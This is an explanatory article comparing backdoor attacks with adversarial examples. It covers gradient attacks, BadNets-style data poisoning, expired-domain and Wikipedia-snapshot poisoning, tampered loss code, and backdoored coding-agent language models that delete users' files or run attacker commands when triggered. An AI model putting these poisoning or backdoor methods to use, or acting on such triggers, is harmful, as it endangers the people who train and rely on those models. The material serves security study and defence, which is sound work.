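# Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples compared: attacker access, computing cost and success against hidden models

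## The two kinds of attack and the usual comparison between them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An attacker has two main ways to make a finished network give the answer they want. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the network before it is used, so that it works normally unless an input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. In an adversarial-example attack, the attacker changes only the input, usually slightly, until the network gets it wrong.

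Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on pictures, text and sound, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025). The attacks are easiest to understand with pictures, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

Both attacks reuse the machinery of ordinary training. A developer collects examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, and picks a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is a number that is small when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the label $y$ a high probability on input $x$, and large when it does not. Training is a search for weights that make the total loss small:

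$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Nobody can find the exact weights that minimize the loss for a large network, so the training program reduces the loss in small steps. It computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats. The developer then checks how often the network is right on examples held back from training. The loss depends on the input as well as the weights, and the same method, backpropagation, computes the gradient with respect to either one.

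### Adversarial examples: a search over inputs

Suppose an attacker wants a road-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit. The weights $\theta$ are now fixed, and the attacker searches over pictures. With $x$ for the original picture and $t$ for the target class, the formulation that Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, give for the search amounts to

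$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} L(\theta, x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows. Without it, the attacker could paste in a photograph of a speed-limit sign. A common measure of the change is the largest alteration to any single pixel, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 means no pixel may change by more than 8 levels. An attack like this, with one chosen wrong answer, is called a targeted attack. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, and so looks within the same budget for the image that maximizes the loss on the true label $y$.

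The quickest method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker computes one gradient with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full budget at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

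$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

The targeted version has the opposite sign because the attacker wants to lower the loss on $t$ rather than raise the loss on $y$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) treats the targeted formula as one step of gradient descent on the search problem above.

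Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, to explain why such a crude step can work. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top \eta$. If $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, every term in that sum is positive, and the total change is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change to the output therefore grows with $n$, while the change to each input stays at $\varepsilon$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

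Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their main support is that the attack succeeds. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an attack with a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits. The attack also changed a much larger network's label for a photograph, using a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

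A single step relies on the gradient at the original picture staying informative all the way to the edge of the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as one built for speed, not for finding the smallest change that works. The iterated form is called projected gradient descent. It takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

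$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

"Proj" is the projection, which sets any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest allowed value. The targeted version again replaces $y$ with $t$ and the plus sign with a minus sign.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The extra steps are hardly necessary against an ordinary network, since the one-step attack alone cut the accuracy of their ordinary network from 99.2% to 6.4%. The extra steps matter more against a network trained on adversarial examples to resist them. One such network, for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

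In the 2017 version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly better solutions. The experiments don't prove this, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that projected gradient descent is still the standard benchmark for defences.

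Faint changes to pixels would be lost when a camera photographed a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for one pattern that lowered the average loss towards the target class across pictures of the sign taken from various distances and angles and in various lights. A mask confined the pattern to patches on the face of the sign, and a penalty term kept it to colours that a printer can reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers resembled graffiti. The classifier labelled a real stop sign with these stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and used full access to it to compute the stickers. They did this once for the sign, not once for each frame, so "one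 perturbation per input" can mean one per object.

### Backdoors: a change to the weights

A backdoor attacker holds the pattern fixed and looks for weights to suit it. Write $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added. In the formulation of Ge and colleagues, the attacker wants weights that minimise the sum of two losses over the training examples:

$$\theta_{\text{backdoor}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + L(\theta, T(x_i), t) \Big]$$

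The left-hand term is ordinary training. The right-hand term rewards the label $t$ whenever the trigger is present.

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the two attacks as problems of the same type. To make an adversarial example, the attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ that changes the network's answer on one given $x$. To make a backdoor, the attacker looks for new weights, close to the old ones, and a small trigger $\delta$, such that the answer stays the same for every clean $x$ and changes for every $x + \delta$. The paper illustrates the difference with the decision boundary, which separates inputs with different labels. An adversarial example is a point pushed just across the boundary, whereas a backdoor attacker moves the boundary so that adding the same $\delta$ carries any point well past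 it. In principle, a backdoor attacker could tune the trigger and the weights together, but Jin and colleagues call that problem difficult to solve directly.

The method that made backdoors a research subject is simpler. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who sends training data and a network design to an outside company and gets back a trained network. The customer tests it on private images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest company may do anything except change the design. On the MNIST digits the attack goes like this:

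1. Choose a trigger. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where clean digits are always dark.
2. Pick some training images at random, stamp the trigger on copies of them, and add the copies to the training set.
3. Label the copies with the wrong digit that the attacker wants.
4. Train the network on the mixture.
5. Once the network is in use, show it an input that carries the trigger.

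Gu and colleagues tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of true digit and false digit. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On stamped images, the network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The customer's test uses only clean images, so it cannot reveal the backdoor. In some runs, step 4 also required them to adjust the training settings before the error would settle. A dishonest training company can do this, but someone who only supplies data cannot.

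They then tested a backdoor on stop signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The training set was 8,612 pictures of US road signs in three groups: stop, speed limit and warning. After training, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign, but not how often it does.

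Backdoored models also vary in how normally they behave on clean inputs. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average clean accuracy fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked accuracy separately for each group of signs might well have noticed the problem.

So a sticker on a stop sign can serve either attack. Eykholt and colleagues computed a sticker to fool a network that had not been tampered with, whereas Gu and colleagues trained a network to respond to an ordinary sticker. Gu and colleagues compared their attack with the computed stickers and noted that being free to choose the trigger could make theirs less noticeable. The two success rates can't be compared directly, because Eykholt and colleagues counted video frames of a physical sign, while Gu and colleagues counted test images with a square pasted in digitally.

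Later attacks keep the general method of BadNets but change its details. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences, lists attacks that plant a backdoor through the training data, through the training code or by editing the weights directly.

### Access and scoring

Both formulas for adversarial examples contain the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights has white-box access, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs. NIST reserves "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls the range of cases in between "gray-box", such as knowing a network's design but not its weights.

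Black-box attackers can't compute the target model's gradient, so they commonly use one of two methods. In a transfer attack, they make the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a network of their own, and hope that it also fools the target. In a query attack, they send the target many slightly different inputs and use its outputs to search for an adversarial example.

"White-box" has a different meaning in writing on backdoors. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), calls a backdoor attack white-box when the attacker knows the training set. Whether the finished network is hidden matters much less to a backdoor attacker, who has already decided what the trigger will do.

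The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy, which Li and colleagues call benign accuracy, is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attacker needs both to be high, since a network with poor clean accuracy would not be deployed. For the yellow square on the stop sign, the attack success rate was 90.3% and clean accuracy was 89.3%.

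An adversarial-example attack does not change a network's accuracy on clean images, so papers on these attacks often report accuracy under attack. An accuracy of 6.4% means that the network misclassified 93.6% of the attacked images, including the few it would have misclassified without the attack. Success rates also depend on the attack's goal, because an untargeted attack on MNIST succeeds with any of the nine wrong digits, while a targeted attack needs a specific one.

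### The usual comparison

In 2024 Ge and colleagues put the standard view of the two attacks into a few lines, and it comes to three claims.

- **Training control.** A backdoor attacker must be able to tamper with the training of the target model, through its data or its code. An attacker who uses adversarial examples need not.
- **Computing cost.** Adversarial examples demand heavy computation, and each new input needs its own. A trigger, once planted, costs nothing to reuse.
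- **Transfer.** Adversarial examples often fail on models that the attacker cannot inspect, whereas backdoors have high success rates.

Several papers make versions of this comparison. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in systems that learn by trial and error, says the attacks differ mainly in when the attacker needs access to the model and how much effort goes into the pattern. It says a block of colour is enough for a backdoor, while random or simple patterns do little to an untampered model. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) contrasts a perturbation optimised for one input with persistent behaviour implanted during training. According to *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), the vast majority of backdoor attacks require at least control over the training pipeline.

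Ge and colleagues, like *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe the limits of existing attacks in order to introduce a new one that is supposed to avoid them, so both may overstate those limits. The two 2020 reviews had less reason to do so, though they disagree with each other on some points.

Li and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker controls. In a backdoor attack, the attacker controls training but not inference, the stage at which the finished model handles new inputs. In an adversarial attack, the attacker does not control training and must query the model repeatedly at inference, for its outputs or even its gradients, to optimise a perturbation. Because this optimisation takes time, Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks often cannot run in real time. In their view, the attacks also have different causes. Adversarial examples exploit the gap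 between how models and people respond to a picture, while backdoors exploit a network's surplus capacity to learn, which lets it pick up an extra rule.

The entry for backdoors at inference cannot be literally right, because someone still has to add the trigger to the input, for example by putting the Post-it on the sign. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, class backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, and NIST calls them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both kinds of data. Li and colleagues mean only that the backdoor attacker has nothing to query or optimise once the model is in use. But the claim about training control then understates what a backdoor requires, since the attacker needs access to the input as well as to training.

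The claim about computation also needs qualifying. Goodfellow and colleagues called their gradient-based methods "simple" and "cheap", and the one-step attack needs only one gradient calculation. If adversarial examples take a lot of computation, it must be for other reasons, such as the many steps of a stronger attack or the many queries to a hidden model.

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, put more weight on the backdoor attacker's freedom to choose the trigger. They say an adversarial perturbation is usually specific to one input and depends on the model, whereas a trigger is arbitrary and works on any input. The attacker can choose something convenient, such as a pair of black-framed glasses, and Gao and colleagues think this makes backdoors more robust to changes of viewpoint and lighting. The stop-sign stickers show that a computed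 pattern can also survive such changes, though Eykholt and colleagues had to design their search to make the pattern robust.

Gao and colleagues say almost the opposite of the usual comparison about transfer. They state without qualification that adversarial examples transfer between models for the same task, even when the models differ in architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported in 2014 that a variety of classifiers often misclassify the same adversarial example. Ge and colleagues say only that success rates are "not always" satisfactory against mainstream black-box models in the real world. All three statements can be true if transfer is common between research networks when any wrong answer will do, and much less reliable when the attacker wants one particular answer from a commercial system.

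## What each attacker must control and know

A backdoor attacker can run the target model's whole training process, as the dishonest company does in BadNets, or slip a few pictures into a collection that someone else will train on. Researchers have planted backdoors both ways and in several others, including one that needs no training at all. That last method is an exception to the first claim in the usual comparison, that a backdoor attacker must control the target model's training.

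### Contributing training data

The least powerful backdoor attacker only contributes data. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. Gu and colleagues gave their stamped pictures the wrong label, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps a label that a human checker would accept.

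Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. A dirty-label attacker contributes training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares and labels them "speed limit". A clean-label attacker contributes pictures of real speed-limit signs with yellow squares, also labelled "speed limit", so someone who inspects them will find no wrong labels.

The correct labels also make the attack harder. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) explains that the content of a clean-label example already fits the target class. The network can reach a low loss by recognising the speed-limit sign, so it may never learn to use the square.

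One remedy is to make the sign itself harder to recognise, so that the square becomes the more reliable clue. Turner and colleagues did this in 2019 by altering the target-class pictures with adversarial perturbations or a generative model, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) credits them with the first clean-label backdoor. Using adversarial perturbations to plant a backdoor can require knowledge of the victim's model. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which concerns programs that interpret speech, the attacker has a proxy model with an architecture similar to the victim's. Even with such help, clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data than dirty-label attacks and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*.

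Other requirements vary by method. Of the eleven clean-label attacks that *Checkerboard* (2026) compares, nine involve machine learning on the attacker's side and eight need data. The attacker in *Narcissus* (2022) needs representative examples of the target class, whereas earlier methods relied on knowing the whole training set. The poisoned examples in *Narcissus* made up 0.05% of the training set. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), the attacker supplies data for one class, such as one person's photographs for a face-recognition system, and knows nothing about the victim's model or the other classes.

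An attacker who supplies one example in two thousand influences training, but it would be odd to call that control.

### Poisoning data from the web

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can get examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider could do this.

Split-view poisoning exploits how large image datasets are distributed. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with captions, and users must download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, so an attacker can buy one and put any picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each, at July 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about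 40,000 pictures. Existing poisoning attacks on this kind of data often needed to control no more than 0.01% of it.

Even a new dataset can contain links to expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by the time it was released in August 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether people still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each one and logging the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

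The attacker can't change the captions, because they are fixed in the published list, but can still make a picture and its caption disagree by finding a suitable caption and replacing the picture. Clean labels help an attacker mainly when someone inspects the data, and nobody can inspect hundreds of millions of pictures by hand.

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images to text. The model then gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a similar test, they made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular images and used no trigger, so they show that an outsider can influence a model through this route but do not test a backdoor.

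The other method, frontrunning, applies to sources such as Wikipedia, where volunteers soon remove malicious edits. Many language models train on official snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site. The English snapshot starts on the 1st and 20th of each month, takes nearly a day, and copies articles in a predictable order. For most articles, Carlini and colleagues could predict the copying time to within about 30 minutes. An attacker can edit an article just before that time, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards.

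"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates, based on how quickly past edits were reverted, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median for the other languages studied was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Both methods are meant to work for a fairly unskilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge. Even so, Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and none looked malicious.

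After their warning, six datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader detect and reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

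### Altering the training code

An attacker who cannot access the training data may still be able to change the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that companies take much of this code from open-source projects with dozens of contributors. Their attacker slips a change into the code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attacker must still know the task, the general kind of data and the likely network designs.

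For each batch of training examples, the altered code does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$.
2. It adds the trigger to copies of the inputs, gives them the attacker's label and computes their loss $\ell_{m^*}$.
3. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses to the training program:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$$

The rest of the program runs as usual. The network learns the backdoor even if every example in the dataset is clean.

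Someone who runs the training can try several values of $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't. The altered code therefore calculates them during training, choosing the non-negative values, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient $\alpha_0 \nabla \ell_m + \alpha_1 \nabla \ell_{m^*}$ as short as possible. Unless that gradient is zero, a small step against it lowers the losses for both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

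Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A nine-pixel trigger made the network label pictures "hen" 99% of the time. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was 65.3%, the same as without the attack. They also added a single-pixel trigger to a network that was already trained. This trigger also worked 99% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 69.1% to 68.9%.

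A careful reviewer could find the malicious code by reading it, but automatic tests might well miss it. In the three most popular code repositories of this type, the tests checked only the shape of the loss and not its value.

An attacker who alters the training code has less power than someone who runs the training. It is less clear whether this attacker has more power than a data contributor. The altered code affects the training directly, but the attacker has to get it into software that the victim uses, while a data contributor needs no access to the software.

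### Running the training

In BadNets, the company hired to train the model controls the data, the training program and the finished weights. A newer version of this attacker takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, trains it further and publishes the result. Because large language models are so expensive to train, people have a strong incentive to share them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that an attacker who compromises one popular model can therefore affect many users.

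Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A coding agent is a language model that reads files and runs commands on a user's computer.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their attacker controls the data and method of further training, but loses all control once the model is public. The trigger is a keyword in something that an agent built on the model reads while it works, such as a file. In one version, the keyword makes the agent delete the user's working files.

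The attack needed a lot of poison. Syros and colleagues tested it on five open-source projects that were not in the training data, with one poisoned example for every so many clean ones:

| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Attack success rate on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|
| up to 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 32.7% to 63.4% |
| 50% | 84.1% to 94.8% |

The training set also contained a matching example without the trigger for each poisoned example, to teach the model to respond to the trigger and not to its surroundings. A rate of 50% therefore means poisoned examples made up a quarter of the whole set.

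An outsider contributing a few examples to someone else's project could hardly supply a quarter of the data. The attacker also has to control what the examples contain. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples included reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger one.

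An attacker who runs the training can also repair the damage that poisoning does to the model. Poisoning lowered the smaller model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. Syros and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, and the score rose to 35.6%. The backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time. The repair worked less well on the larger model, whose score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%.

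### Editing the finished weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the model's training. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), also from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors in already trained language models by editing fewer than ten neurons. The attacker must be able to change the weights file and run the model. The basic method involves no training, while a refined version uses a few hundred gradient steps on only the edited neurons.

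A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the last feed-forward block of the network, thousands of neurons each add something to a running total that determines the next token. If the vector $h$ represents the text so far, neuron $n$ adds

$$a_n(h)\,w_n^d, \qquad a_n(h) = \mathrm{silu}\big(\langle w_n^g, h\rangle\big)\,\langle w_n^u, h\rangle$$

The function $\mathrm{silu}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The gate weights $w_n^g$ therefore determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights $w_n^d$ determine which tokens it makes more likely.

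Zeng and colleagues looked for dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. They rewrote each neuron's weights so that it stays almost inactive on ordinary text but pushes the model towards one chosen token when the trigger is present. A chain of these neurons can produce a short command, using about one neuron per token. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea in February 2026.

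Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the block's more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights. They fitted the edit on 23 sample sessions. The model then issued the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, succeeding 51.0% of the time after fitting on 23 sessions and 83.7% after fitting on 2,393. Zeng and colleagues call the larger models "equally vulnerable", which seems inconsistent with these figures.

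Anyone can edit their own copy of an open-weight model, but an attacker still has to get other people to use the edited copy. If a company keeps its weights secret, the attacker would have to be an insider with permission to change them, or someone who has broken in.

The edit also leaves traces. TechRadar's news report on the work, *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, notes that comparing the weights with the original reveals even tiny changes. Many users run a compressed or further-trained copy, in which most weights differ from the original anyway, but Zeng and colleagues argue that a backdoor still stands out because it changes a few neurons by a lot. They also had an AI agent build a detector that doesn't need the original for comparison. It caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

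A backdoor attacker has to alter the model's final weights, either directly or by changing a small part of the training data or a piece of the training code.

### Getting the trigger into an input

Whatever route they take, most backdoor attackers need access twice, first to change the model and again, possibly months later, to put the trigger into an input.

The attacker may also need to place the trigger precisely. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested triggers that always appeared in the bottom left corner of the poisoned training pictures. Moving the trigger by one row or column of pixels at test time severely weakened the attack.

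With some backdoors, the attacker needs no later access because users unknowingly include the trigger in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used their altered loss code to backdoor a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director notorious for bad films. The backdoored program classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 53% for an untampered program, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

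In their comparison of attacks, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mark later access as optional only for blind backdoors. But backdoors planted in other ways can also use triggers that occur naturally. Zeng and colleagues describe edited models that could respond to a date, the name of a company's code repository in a user's request, or the name of a server in a program's output. An attacker who relies on such a trigger gives up some control over when the backdoor activates and whom it affects.

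### What an adversarial-example attacker needs

An attacker who uses adversarial examples must always get an altered input to the model, but how much the attacker can learn about the model ranges from everything to nothing.

**The weights.** An attacker with white-box access can use the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent directly.

**Output scores.** Some systems return a probability for each possible label. The attacker can calculate the loss from these probabilities, nudge the input slightly and see how the loss changes. For a small step $h$ in a direction $u$,

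$$\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\cdot u \;\approx\; \frac{L(\theta, x+hu, t) - L(\theta, x-hu, t)}{2h}$$

Each estimate takes two queries and gives the slope in only one direction. The attacker can repeat this for many directions to approximate the gradient without seeing the weights.

If the system returns only its top label, a small nudge to the image usually doesn't change that label, so the attacker learns little from it. The attacker can instead start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original picture, keeping only the changes that leave the label wrong. Once the image is close to the decision boundary, small nudges do change the label, and the attacker can use those changes to work out which way the boundary runs.

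In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need to query the target model, but must know its task and have a surrogate model for a similar task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list attacks with no access to the target as possible only when the attacker will accept any wrong answer.

At the lowest level of access, all an attacker needs from the target is a chance to submit one input. But attackers with less access usually need more queries or are less likely to succeed.

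### Which assumption is weaker?

Security researchers prefer attacks that require less access and knowledge, because more people could carry them out. They disagree about which of the two attacks requires less.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compare backdoors with universal perturbations, which are single changes that make an untampered model err on most inputs. An adversarial patch is a universal perturbation confined to one part of the picture, like a sticker. They argue that a pixel-pattern trigger has the same effect as a patch, but that the backdoor attacker must modify the model while the patch attacker only needs to observe it. They therefore call the backdoor attack's threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, "strictly inferior".

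Xiang and colleagues had argued the opposite shortly before. In their view, adversarial examples require the attacker to steal a model, which should be harder in practice than becoming a malicious data contributor. Developers of large systems often gather data from the public or from many sources, some of which could be attackers.

Neither argument works as stated. One threat model is *strictly* inferior to another only if its attacker needs everything the other attacker needs, and something more. That is true of Zeng and colleagues' attack, because an attacker who edits the weights has the whole model and could compute an adversarial patch for it instead. It isn't true of an attacker who contributes data and changes the model without seeing it, or of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own blind attacker.

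Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that backdoor triggers can be much smaller than universal perturbations, and one of their triggers is a single pixel. Backdoors also differ in their effects, because they can make a model do something more complicated than give a wrong label. One of their triggers made a program that counts the faces in a photograph identify particular people instead, with 62% accuracy.

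The premise about stealing weakens Xiang and colleagues' argument. On the same page, they say that an attacker can use a surrogate classifier that behaves similarly to the target, and an attacker with a good surrogate doesn't need to steal anything. They also omit that the backdoor attacker must deliver the trigger later.

Which attacker has the easier task depends on the target, as three cases show.

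Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and compute adversarial examples with full access to the model. A backdoor attacker can't change the official copy without breaking in, so they must publish an altered copy and hope the victim picks it. According to Zeng and colleagues, people who run their own agents often use compressed, merged or further-trained copies from public sites. That makes the backdoor attack plausible, but it still requires more from the attacker than downloading the weights.

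Xiang and colleagues are right that the weights of a closed commercial service would be hard to steal. But a customer can send queries, and someone with no account can try a transfer attack. To plant a backdoor, an outsider needs access to the company's training data or the shared code it uses, or an insider's help. If the company produces its own data and guards its code, adversarial examples are much easier to attempt than backdoors, though they may not succeed.

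A system trained on scraped data is the best case for Xiang and colleagues. The backdoor attacker needs only a small budget and a public list of web addresses, and never has to see the model. Zeng and colleagues cite concurrent work by Hu and colleagues (2026), who poisoned the data for the first stage of training to plant backdoors that run commands in agents, and found that the backdoors survived later clean training. But the attacker must act before the developer downloads the data and cannot be sure that the poison will survive filtering. If the dataset is public, an adversarial-example attacker can also use it to train a surrogate on much the same pictures as the target.

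Here is what each attack requires:

| Attack | What the attacker must change | What the attacker must know or see | Access to the input later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | Some training examples, but not their labels | Often examples of the target class; sometimes a model like the victim's | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Some training examples and their labels | The task | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
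| Blind backdoor | The code that computes the loss | The task, the kind of data and the likely network designs | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
| Backdoor by a dishonest trainer | Data and training method | Everything about the training | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
| Backdoor by editing weights | A few weights in the finished model | The weights | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
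| White-box adversarial example | Nothing in the model | The weights | Yes |
| Query attack with scores | Nothing in the model | The probabilities for many inputs | Yes |
| Query attack with labels only | Nothing in the model | The top answers for many inputs | Yes |
| Transfer attack | Nothing in the model | The task, and a surrogate model for it | Yes |

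## How much computation each attack costs, and who pays for it

An attacker may have to do some work once, before attacking anything, and may have to pay for queries to the target. The victim may also unknowingly do some of the attacker's work. The usual comparison omits these and covers only the computation for each new input, which is said to be heavy for adversarial examples and zero for a reused trigger.

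### Counting the work in passes

A convenient unit of computation is the forward-and-backward pass, or "pass". In one pass, the computer runs a picture forward through the network to find the loss, then works backward to find the gradient. Training takes one pass per picture in each epoch, which is one trip through the whole training set. Projected gradient descent takes one pass per step.

Suppose an attacker has the weights of an image classifier and runs 40 steps, as Mądry and colleagues did on MNIST. Each adversarial example costs 40 passes. Training a network of the same size on 50,000 pictures for 100 epochs costs

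$$50{,}000 \times 100 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ passes},$$

which would pay for 125,000 adversarial examples. A backdoor attacker who starts from a finished network can get by with fine-tuning, which means training it a little further. One epoch of fine-tuning on the same pictures costs 50,000 passes, or as much as 1,250 adversarial examples. If a single gradient step is enough to fool the network, the attacker can make 40 times as many adversarial examples for the same work.

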